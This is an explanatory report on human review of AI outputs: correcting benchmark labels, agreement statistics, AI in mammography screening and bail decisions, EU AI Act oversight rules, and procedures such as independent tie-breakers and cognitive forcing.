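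Li and colleagues took more precautions against swaying their reviewer. A team member ruled on 163 items where JEV, GPT-6 or both contradicted the label, plus 20 controls where both judges agreed with it. The reviewer didn't know which items were controls and could not use an AI assistant. When an item had two candidate answers, the team relabelled them and shuffled their order. The reviewer could also rule that both answers were acceptable, that neither was, or that the question had no clear ruling. After the review, 36 of the 183 items had no decisive label.

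The corrections reversed the ranking of JEV and GPT-6 on 240 HaluEval answers. JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7% against the old labels. With the corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%.

GPT-6's 98.3% is probably a little too high. Both judges had matched the old label on 204 of the 240 answers, and the reviewer checked only six of those labels, all of which were correct. But if 5% of the 204 labels were wrong, a random check of six would find no wrong labels about three times in four. GPT-6 would then have about ten uncounted errors, more than the four counted against it. Li and colleagues note that their review was not a random audit of the benchmarks.

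Li and colleagues had planned for a second person to rule on every item. Instead, Claude Fable 5.1 did the second pass, and an author decided the 39 items on which it differed from the human reviewer. They disclose this change and point out that Claude may share weaknesses with the judges under study. A person made every final ruling, but no second person checked the 144 rulings Claude agreed with, so a mistake that Claude and the reviewer both made would have gone unnoticed.

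### What agreement between reviewers can prove

Researchers often defend their labels by reporting how often two reviewers agreed. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two people who mostly use the same label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

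Suppose two reviewers agree on 85% of items, and each marks 80% of them "hallucinated". By chance alone, both would choose that label on 64% of items (80% × 80%) and both would choose the other on 4% (20% × 20%), so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 68%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which means the reviewers achieved just over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

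Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers were in almost this position. They agreed with each other on 88% of the QAGS-C disputes and 83% of the SummEval ones, and the final ruling was "hallucinated" in 83% and 73% of cases, respectively. If each reviewer used that label about as often as it appeared in the final rulings, kappa was about 0.57 on both datasets, despite the five-point difference in raw agreement.

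The same raw agreement gives a higher kappa when labels are more evenly spread. In Li and colleagues' study, the reviewer and the LLM agreed on 83.5% of items in JudgeBench (kappa 0.74), 92.9% in HaluEval (0.81), and only 58.0% in RewardBench (0.29), where many items compare the quality of chat responses. With agreement that low, a different reviewer might well have settled many of the RewardBench disputes differently.

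Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement caused by a shared influence. Suppose two reviewers see the same suggested answer to each yes-or-no item, and half the suggestions are "yes". Without reading the items, each reviewer independently accepts 90% of the suggestions and reverses a random 10%. They both accept 81% of the suggestions and both reverse 1%, so they agree on 82% of the items. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.64, higher than for the two reviewers who agreed on 85%. Kappa stays the same however many suggestions are right, but each reviewer is right on 74% of the items if 80% of the suggestions are right and on only 10% if every suggestion is wrong.

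Real reviewers read the items, but they can still agree more often because they anchor on the same suggestions. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, five people unanimously chose 8% of the themes GPT-4 suggested when they weren't shown the suggestions, and 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance.

High kappas between a person and a model need the same caution. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.93 between GPT-5.4-mini's annotations and the judgements of two authors, who examined 150 research ideas and audited the model's output. If they read the model's label before choosing their own, those values partly measure how willing they were to accept it. To measure how well the model labels ideas, they would have needed to label some before seeing its answers.

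### When the people disagree too

Using several independent reviewers reduces the influence of any one of them, but combining their answers into one label creates a different problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines three benchmarks that researchers use to compare LLM judges with human ratings of software. One contains 400 commit messages, which are programmers' short descriptions of changes to their code. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it explained the reason for the change, and the median rating became the reference label.

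All six raters gave the same rating to only 21% of the messages. On half of them, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points. The single label doesn't show this disagreement, so a judge that differs from it by one point looks equally wrong whether the raters agreed or were divided.

The combined label can also make an AI judge look better than a person. On the half of the messages that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the combined label was 0.63 (on a scale like kappa's), while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But the combined label is a middle value that leaves out most individual quirks, so it is easier to match than another person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the middle value of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 was not significant.

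Selecting items because raters disagreed about them can also mislead. Those raters are bound to agree poorly on the selected items, so anyone whose ratings played no part in the selection looks better by comparison. He and colleagues demonstrated this on another benchmark by putting a human rater in the AI judge's place. On the code summaries that the other two raters disagreed about, this person appeared to beat them by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Across all items in the three benchmarks, the best AI judges from the original studies scored below the comparable human figure, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently outscore those judges.

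A similar caution applies to disputes between models and labels, because a benchmark's labels are least accurate on the items where a model contradicts them. In the invented benchmark, 90% of all labels were right, but only 61% of the labels on disputed items were. When both models disagreed with a QAGS-C label, Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time, but they changed only 22 of the dataset's 235 labels, or about 9%.

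## What has human review of AI achieved in real workplaces?

Unlike most rulings on benchmark labels, decisions in breast screening can be tested against later events, because most missed cancers come to light within a few years. Screening programmes that added AI have found more cancers without recalling more healthy women. In courts, risk scores have changed few decisions, and the first randomised trial found no gain in accuracy. Professionals in both settings often overruled AI, sometimes with good reason.

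### When a radiologist and an AI system disagree

In the British screening programme, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), Warren, Venton and colleagues tested what would happen if Google's AI system replaced the second reader. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate under each centre's own rules. The rulings affected nobody's care, but the task was close to the readers' normal work. More than three years of follow-up showed which women had cancer.

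The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration (of 723) | 403 | 473 |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 347 | 356 |
| False alarms before arbitration | about 3,900 | about 5,300 |
| False alarms after arbitration | about 1,570 | about 1,440 |

With AI as the second reader, the first two readings flagged 70 more cancers, but arbitration reduced the gain to nine. Most of the cancers lost in arbitration were ones doctors had originally found only later, between screenings or at the next screening. Arbitration also removed nearly three-quarters of the false alarms.

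The arbitrators dismissed the AI's recalls of 2,400 women. Of these women, 2,307 did not have cancer and 93, about one in 26, had cancer that doctors found then or within about three years. The arbitrators also upheld the AI's recalls of 817 women who did not have cancer.

The readers could not easily have caught the cancer in all 93 women. Experts had recorded the cancer's position in 84 of them. In 36 of those, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who checked that spot had no reason to recall the woman. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have dismissed some flags because they saw no change since the earlier images.

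Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, a live Swedish trial, dismissed almost all the cases that only the AI had flagged. Two radiologists and an AI system read mammograms from 54,991 women, and radiologists then discussed the flagged cases. The first two columns below come from *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, and the third is their product.

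| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists recalled a woman three times as often when one of them had flagged her as when only the AI had. Yet an AI-only flag was about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as a flag from one radiologist. The radiologists may have demanded too much evidence before acting on the AI's flags, or they may have picked out nearly all the cancers and been right to dismiss the rest. To find out, the researchers need to count later cancers among the women who were not recalled, which they had not yet done when AuntMinnie reported the results.

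Better arbitration would not catch every missed cancer. In the simulated screening reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The AI had flagged 13 of them. Neither the AI nor the first reader had flagged the other 32, so there was no disagreement to settle.

### Live programmes that found more cancers

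AI can help even when radiologists reject many of its flags. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany. For each examination, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use AI-supported software. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious region.

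Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of the cancers found in the AI group. These figures cover only cancers found at that screening, so they don't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used the AI. The radiologists chose when to use it, so differences between the two groups of women could explain some of the gain.

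Radiologists found far fewer cancers per recall when they overruled the AI after it called a mammogram normal. They sent 8,032 such cases to a consensus meeting, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Across the whole AI group, they found one cancer for every seven recalls.

The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work and no increase in false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening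 Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial established that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

### Judges and risk scores

In many American courts, judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores, including a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial decisions. People who saw an algorithm's score predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm. They also made fewer false-positive errors about both black and white defendants, but the score affected the two groups differently when the risk was high.

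Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested a score in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each arrested person, the judge either required cash bail or accepted a signed promise to return. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the score's recommendation, which was based on the person's age and criminal history.

The judge's decision went against the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where it was available, compared with 30.1% of the cases where the judge never saw it. Showing the recommendation therefore changed the outcome in roughly one case in 18. An override rate on its own is a poor measure of how much a person relies on a system.

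The accuracy of these decisions is hard to measure because nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. The random assignment helps because both sets of cases should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well. Suppose the judge released without bail 60 people who behaved well per 100 cases with the recommendation, and 55 per 100 without it. The judge must then have required bail needlessly from five more people per 100 cases when there was no recommendation.

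Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. Following it automatically would have produced more errors, mostly by requiring bail unnecessarily. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations only where the judge overrode them, so the overrides must have been right more often than wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the same lack of improvement across race and gender.

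Judges in another American city overrode their algorithm much less successfully. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had done so at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. But the study covered only 62 judges, so the top 10% were about six people.

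Overrides can also make decisions less fair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Stevenson and Doleac's study of a sentencing score in Virginia. Judges departed from the score's advice more leniently for some groups, but their departures gave black defendants longer sentences. The score's influence also weakened over time, whereas growing automation bias would have strengthened it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In the laboratory experiment, by contrast, inexperienced radiologists followed most wrong suggestions about mammograms. Judges have their own information and may doubt a simple score. Researchers studying courts also can't plant obvious errors, so they could miss over-reliance that an experiment would reveal.

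### A score that helped social workers

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, point out that the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge. Their own randomised trial involved about 170 child-protection workers and 4,681 cases in one American county. Teams of about five workers read reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided within minutes which families to investigate. In randomly chosen cases, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that used past records to estimate a child's risk of entering foster care.

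Children whose cases had a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families. The teams also investigated black children with low scores less often, without a detectable increase in harm. That second result is less certain because only 4% of the children were black.

The teams' notes suggest that the algorithm helped by saving them from searching through a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation and recent changes at home. The algorithm used only past records, so the workers could add this newer information. The benefit didn't come from obeying the score, as the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than workers who could consult it.

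A software fault caused another agency's scoring tool to show some wrong scores, which accidentally tested whether workers could spot them. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the agency introduced it, but that workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong.

### What makes review harder at work

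The cases that matter at work are often much rarer than the planted errors in laboratory experiments. Of the 8,732 arbitrations in Warren and colleagues' study, 8,148 concerned women without cancer. A reader who dismissed every flag would have been right 93% of the time but missed every cancer in those cases.

A less reliable system may keep people more alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI system learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. The result suggests that an employer can't predict the quality of the final decisions from the quality of the AI alone.

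Caseload also limits how much reviewers can check. The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had not classified. Normal mammograms are quicker to read, which explains some of the difference, but the tag may also have led radiologists to look less carefully in some cases.

AI can also shift work from routine reading to arbitration. At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. Warren and colleagues still estimated a 36% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Because routine readings fell by half, a manager who cut staff by the same proportion would leave too little time for arbitration.

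Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that an error caused by an unreasonable workload isn't automation bias. Reviewers who have no time to look at the evidence need fewer cases, because training them to resist bias won't help.

Reviewers may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves. If a judge releases someone against a harsh recommendation and that person commits a crime, the judge has to explain the decision alone. If the recommendation was lenient, the judge can point to it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions with and without recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She suggests that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging for judges. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) make a similar point with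 a mathematical model in which a recommendation becomes a default and departing from it carries a penalty. Reviewers in that position might follow advice they think is wrong, and better explanations of the AI's reasoning would not change that.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear than any of these effects, so most experiments are too short to detect it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in doctors' workload might explain part of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they also became less able to check the AI.

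Experience improves judgement only when people find out whether they were right. A judge may learn that someone they released committed a crime, but never learns that someone they jailed would not have. A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI flag may have to wait three years, until the patient's next screening, to learn of the mistake, and a colleague may read that mammogram. Warren and colleagues suggest giving mammogram readers feedback on the AI's predictions and the eventual cancer outcomes.

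### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risks and the setting.

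The Article also mentions automation bias by name. It requires developers to supply the system so that overseers can stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in video footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

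The second person adds less if both tend to make the same mistakes, as pairs of models do. Some correlation is likely, since both people start from the match the system proposed. If each would accept 20% of false matches and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would accept 12%. Requiring both to accept a match can also increase the number of true matches rejected, since two people who each reject 10% of them will together reject up to 20%.

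These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and some policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Do oversight rules assume too much?

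Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment with Chen, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. The policies can therefore make a flawed system look safe and leave front-line officials to take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. He proposes instead that agencies justify using an algorithm, and show that any proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

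The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study illustrate his concern. They had full authority to override the algorithm, and 90% of them made its decisions worse when they did. Article 14 requires that people be able to override an output, but it doesn't require evidence that their overrides are usually right.

The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may also achieve little by itself. Explaining the bias to Skitka's students reduced only one of its two kinds of error. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on developers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

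Green's criticism doesn't apply everywhere. In hospitals and child protection, reviewers improved on what the AI would have done alone, or used it to improve their own work. But researchers had to measure the results to establish this, which supports his demand for evidence before adoption.

Defenders of oversight rules reply that having a person in charge serves purposes besides catching errors. Somebody has to answer for a decision to jail a defendant or refuse a benefit, and a court can question an official about the reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise human judgement. EU data-protection law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a person to intervene, and the EU's AI Act gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems.

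This reply justifies having a responsible person even where that person doesn't improve accuracy. It gives less support for having a reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends, because that reviewer isn't exercising judgement and can explain the decision only by repeating the output.

A right to contest can also make decisions more accurate, because the person affected may know something that isn't in the system's data. The child-protection teams and the better bail judges both seem to have succeeded by using information the algorithm lacked. Someone who appeals against a risk score can supply such information, for instance by showing that a conviction on the record belongs to another person with the same name. The official then has a specific fact to check, which is much easier than deciding whether a score of 14 out of 20 should have been 11.

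## Which review procedures produce better rulings?

The procedure with the best evidence has people answer before they see any model's answer, then has someone else settle the dispute. It beats the AI alone only if those people are reasonably good at the task. Other measures, such as hiding the models' names or letting reviewers say they can't tell, take less work, but researchers have rarely tested whether they produce more correct rulings.

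### A second person breaks the tie

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, taken from ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. They formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI, and worked out what each pair would have decided together with the AI. They compared these decisions with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice. The tie-breaking procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often on average, with gains of 0.2 to 6.6 points depending on the dataset.

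The AI and the first person disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in about 62% of these disputes and the person in the other 38%. The last column below combines these figures with the published rates, so it is approximate.

| Who settles the dispute | Backs the AI when it is right | Rejects the AI when it is wrong | Right, per 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 52 |
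| A second person who has seen neither answer | 71% | 47% | 62 |
| Nobody, because the AI's answer always stands | 100% | 0% | 62 |

Tie-breakers were only slightly better than advised people at telling whether the AI was right. They sided with it 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a gap of 18 points, versus 14 for advised people. They did better overall mainly because they had no earlier answer to defend and the AI was right in most disputes.

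They also did no better, on average, than a rule of always siding with the AI, but results varied by dataset. The procedure increased people's lead on datasets where advised people already beat the AI, and narrowed the gap on those where they fell short of it.

The simulation may make the procedure look better than it is, for two reasons. Its tie-breakers were judging ordinary cases, whereas a real tie-breaker would know that every case she received was in dispute. The procedure also needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain may come from that extra person rather than from the independence of the answers. A fairer comparison would have given the advised group a second person on the same share of cases.

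### How good the people have to be

Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all their errors are independent. On a question with two possible answers, the final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: ha.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: h(1 − a)h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: (1 − h)ah.

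These add up to:

accuracy = 2ha + h²(1 − 2a)

If the AI is right 80% of the time and each person 70%, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time. If each person is right only 51% of the time, the procedure's accuracy falls to 66%, 14 points below the AI alone. With this AI, each person must be right more than two-thirds of the time for the procedure to do better than the AI alone.

The procedure overrules the AI only when both reviewers reject its answer. If each reviewer is 70% accurate, it corrects 9.8 of the AI's errors per 100 questions but also overrules 7.2 of its right answers. If each is 51% accurate, it corrects 5.2 errors and overrules 19.2 right answers.

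Each person's break-even odds of being right are the square root of the AI's odds. An AI that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so each person needs odds of 2 to 1, which means being right 67% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, each person needs about 81%, and if it is right 99% of the time, about 91%. As models improve, fewer people are accurate enough to break ties with them.

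In one of the ten datasets, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine did little better than chance without help. They were right 51.1% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula predicts about 70% for the tie-breaking procedure. That procedure still beat plain AI advice by 6.6 points, because people took so little of the advice, but it did 6 points worse than advice shown with a statement of how accurate the AI was. Following the AI on every review would have been more accurate than any of these procedures.

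In practice, errors are not independent. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, an earlier paper on the same procedure, that when people and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the procedure can't beat both the AI alone and a vote among three people. The tie-breakers in the table rejected a wrong AI answer less than half the time, which suggests that people and AI find many of the same cases hard.

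The strongest practical argument for the procedure, also from the earlier paper, is that it saves labour where an organisation already uses several people. By the formula, three people who are each 70% accurate reach 78.4% accuracy by majority vote, and need 2.42 judgements per case if the third votes only to break ties. Replacing the second person with an AI that is 80% accurate raises accuracy to 82.6% and reduces the human judgements to 1.38 per case. Across six real datasets, the procedure used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the majority vote and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

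### When the tie is between two models

The arithmetic is the same if a second model replaces the first person. If two independent models are right on 80% and 70% of questions, and a reviewer is right on 70% of their disputes, final accuracy is again 82.6%. If the models' errors are as correlated as in the earlier example, the same reviewer brings final accuracy to 79.8%, slightly below the better model's 80%, because her 70% is just short of the 71% threshold.

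Adding a person to review a model's answers may therefore help more than adding a second model that is as accurate as the person, if the person shares fewer of the first model's errors. But Berger and colleagues cite evidence that people's decisions resemble other people's more than a machine's, so a second person brought in to break a tie may share the first person's mistakes.

Replacing the first person with a second model also removes a safeguard. In the original procedure, at least one person has independently given each final answer. With two models, nobody reads the items on which the models agree, so a developer has to audit some of those separately.

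### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

Answering before seeing advice is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. One design had people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them revise, another showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

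| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people avoided, though people who never saw the AI's suggestions did much better still on the meals it got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also led people to follow fewer correct suggestions. On meals where the AI was right, the figures imply that people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. Nobody matched the 75% they would have scored by always copying the AI.

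Forcing therefore helps when the AI is often wrong. If those rates held, forcing would raise accuracy by about four points on disputes where the better model was wrong 38% of the time, but lower it by two or three points where that model was wrong only 10% of the time.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is little reason to insist on any one of them. Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 participants, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often find the designs that best reduce over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the forcing screens more complex, but not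 more mentally demanding.

People tend to stick with their first answer, so a project can record that answer and leave the final decision to a fixed rule or a second person.

### Hiding the models' names

Names and labels change how people rate a text. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice moderately higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when no source was given. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), arguments labelled as human-written got an average rating of 3.90, compared with 3.14 for those labelled as AI-written and 3.02 for unlabelled ones. The difference between the last two was not significant, so the human label accounted for most of the effect.

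Model names can sway LLM judges too. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that labeling a text "Claude" raised its scores and labeling it "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model wrote it. False labels could reverse rankings and shift preferences by up to 50 percentage points.

Hiding models' names doesn't hide their writing styles. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight LLM judges rank answers to 200 medical questions with and without the models' names. With names hidden, the judges still favoured their own model's answers by 1.24 places on average. Showing the names reduced this preference by only 0.09 places. A human reviewer who likes long, confident answers will also keep preferring the model that writes them, even when its name is hidden.

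These experiments measured ratings and rankings, so they don't show how many more disputes a reviewer would settle correctly if she didn't know the models' names. But masking the names takes almost no effort, and it is worth doing even without that evidence. Its one real drawback is that it hides each model's track record, which is useful information. A project can keep the names from the reviewer and still use the track record to decide which of her rulings need a second look.

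### Evidence a reviewer can check

A model's explanations often make people more willing to accept its answer, whether or not that answer is right. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In Berger and colleagues' data, dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice, while the tie-breaking procedure gained about three points.

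So a project should ask the models for evidence that the reviewer can check quickly, such as a quotation with its location, a line-by-line calculation, or a short program to run. The worker in Leeds would learn more from the sentence on the Acas website that gives the date of the change than from a paragraph on why employment tribunals have time limits. A genuine quotation could still mislead her if it concerns a different kind of claim from hers, which is for unpaid notice.

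A reviewer without a trusted source can compare several answers from one model to the same question. Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024), in *RELIC*, watched five people do this by hand. Nobody generated more than five answers to a question, and one person said that if given ten they would still pick three at random. Two accepted a claim if more answers supported it than contradicted it, while another rejected any claim that a single answer contradicted. Reviewers with such different rules would settle the same dispute differently, so the instructions need to state which rule to use.

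Cheng and colleagues then built a system that splits a long answer into separate claims and shows, for each one, the passages in other answers that support or contradict it. Ten people tried it, and the researchers report that it helped participants check the text. The study was too small to show how many more errors people would catch with the system.

### Saying what a disagreement means

Mishra and colleagues, whose participants ignored visible disagreement about used cars, recommend three changes to the screen but have not tested them. The screen should show the separate assessments only when they conflict, indicate how much less reliable the recommendation is in such cases, and explain the conflict instead of giving each side's reasons.

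The hotel review results indirectly support the second change to the tie-breaking procedure. People who saw the AI's accuracy along with its predictions scored nearly 13 points higher than people who saw only the predictions. Seeing the accuracy probably helped by persuading people to follow an AI that was far better than they were. It may not have helped them identify wrong predictions.

A reviewer settling a dispute between two models would benefit from knowing the share of past disputes in which each model was right and the share in which both were wrong. The developer can only calculate these figures from disputes about the same kind of question that have trusted answers. A reviewer who sees the figures before answering will probably lean towards the model that is usually right, so it is better to show them after she has given her first answer.

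### Letting the reviewer say that she can't tell

Reviewers who have to choose will guess when they don't know, and their guesses look the same as informed rulings. A "cannot tell" button helps only if reviewers press it, and AI advice makes them much less likely to press it.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

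In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or saw it automatically.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the third study, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question. Among those with access to the AI, the share who declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, and correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People without the AI, under the same payments, declined 41% of the time.

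Some of this drop in "I don't know" responses would make sense if the AI were more accurate. But participants couldn't tell how accurate their AI was, and neither can a reviewer looking at two models that disagree. The safest course is to offer the "I don't know" button before the reviewer sees either model's answer.

The payment scheme also needs care on two-option questions. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, reviewers gain on average by answering whenever their chance of being right is above 50%, so anyone with even a slight leaning should guess. If a wrong answer costs twice as much, they gain on average only when that chance is above 67%.

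"Neither" and "cannot tell" are different responses. A reviewer who chooses "neither" claims to know that both models are wrong, and should have to give the right answer or name the errors. When several capable reviewers choose "cannot tell", the question itself may be ambiguous. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) uses "cannot tell" responses, along with disagreement between annotators, to measure how ambiguous an item is. It suggests qualification tests, attention checks and audits to stop people from overusing "cannot tell".

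### Sending disputes to specialists

The tie-breaker sees only a minority of cases, so a project can assign a better-qualified person to that role. Berger and colleagues sorted people in five datasets into low, middle and high performers. Low performers whose disputes with the AI went to a high performer did 17 points better than those who only received the AI's advice. When the disputes went to another low performer, the result was one point worse than with advice.

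The researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers that they then used in the simulation, so lucky guessers count as high performers and the 17-point figure is probably too high. But the formula also shows that a more accurate tie-breaker improves the rulings. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the first person 70%, the tie-breaker reviews 38 of every 100 cases. Overall accuracy is 82.6% if the tie-breaker is right on 70% of those disputes, and 90.2% if the tie-breaker is right on 90%.

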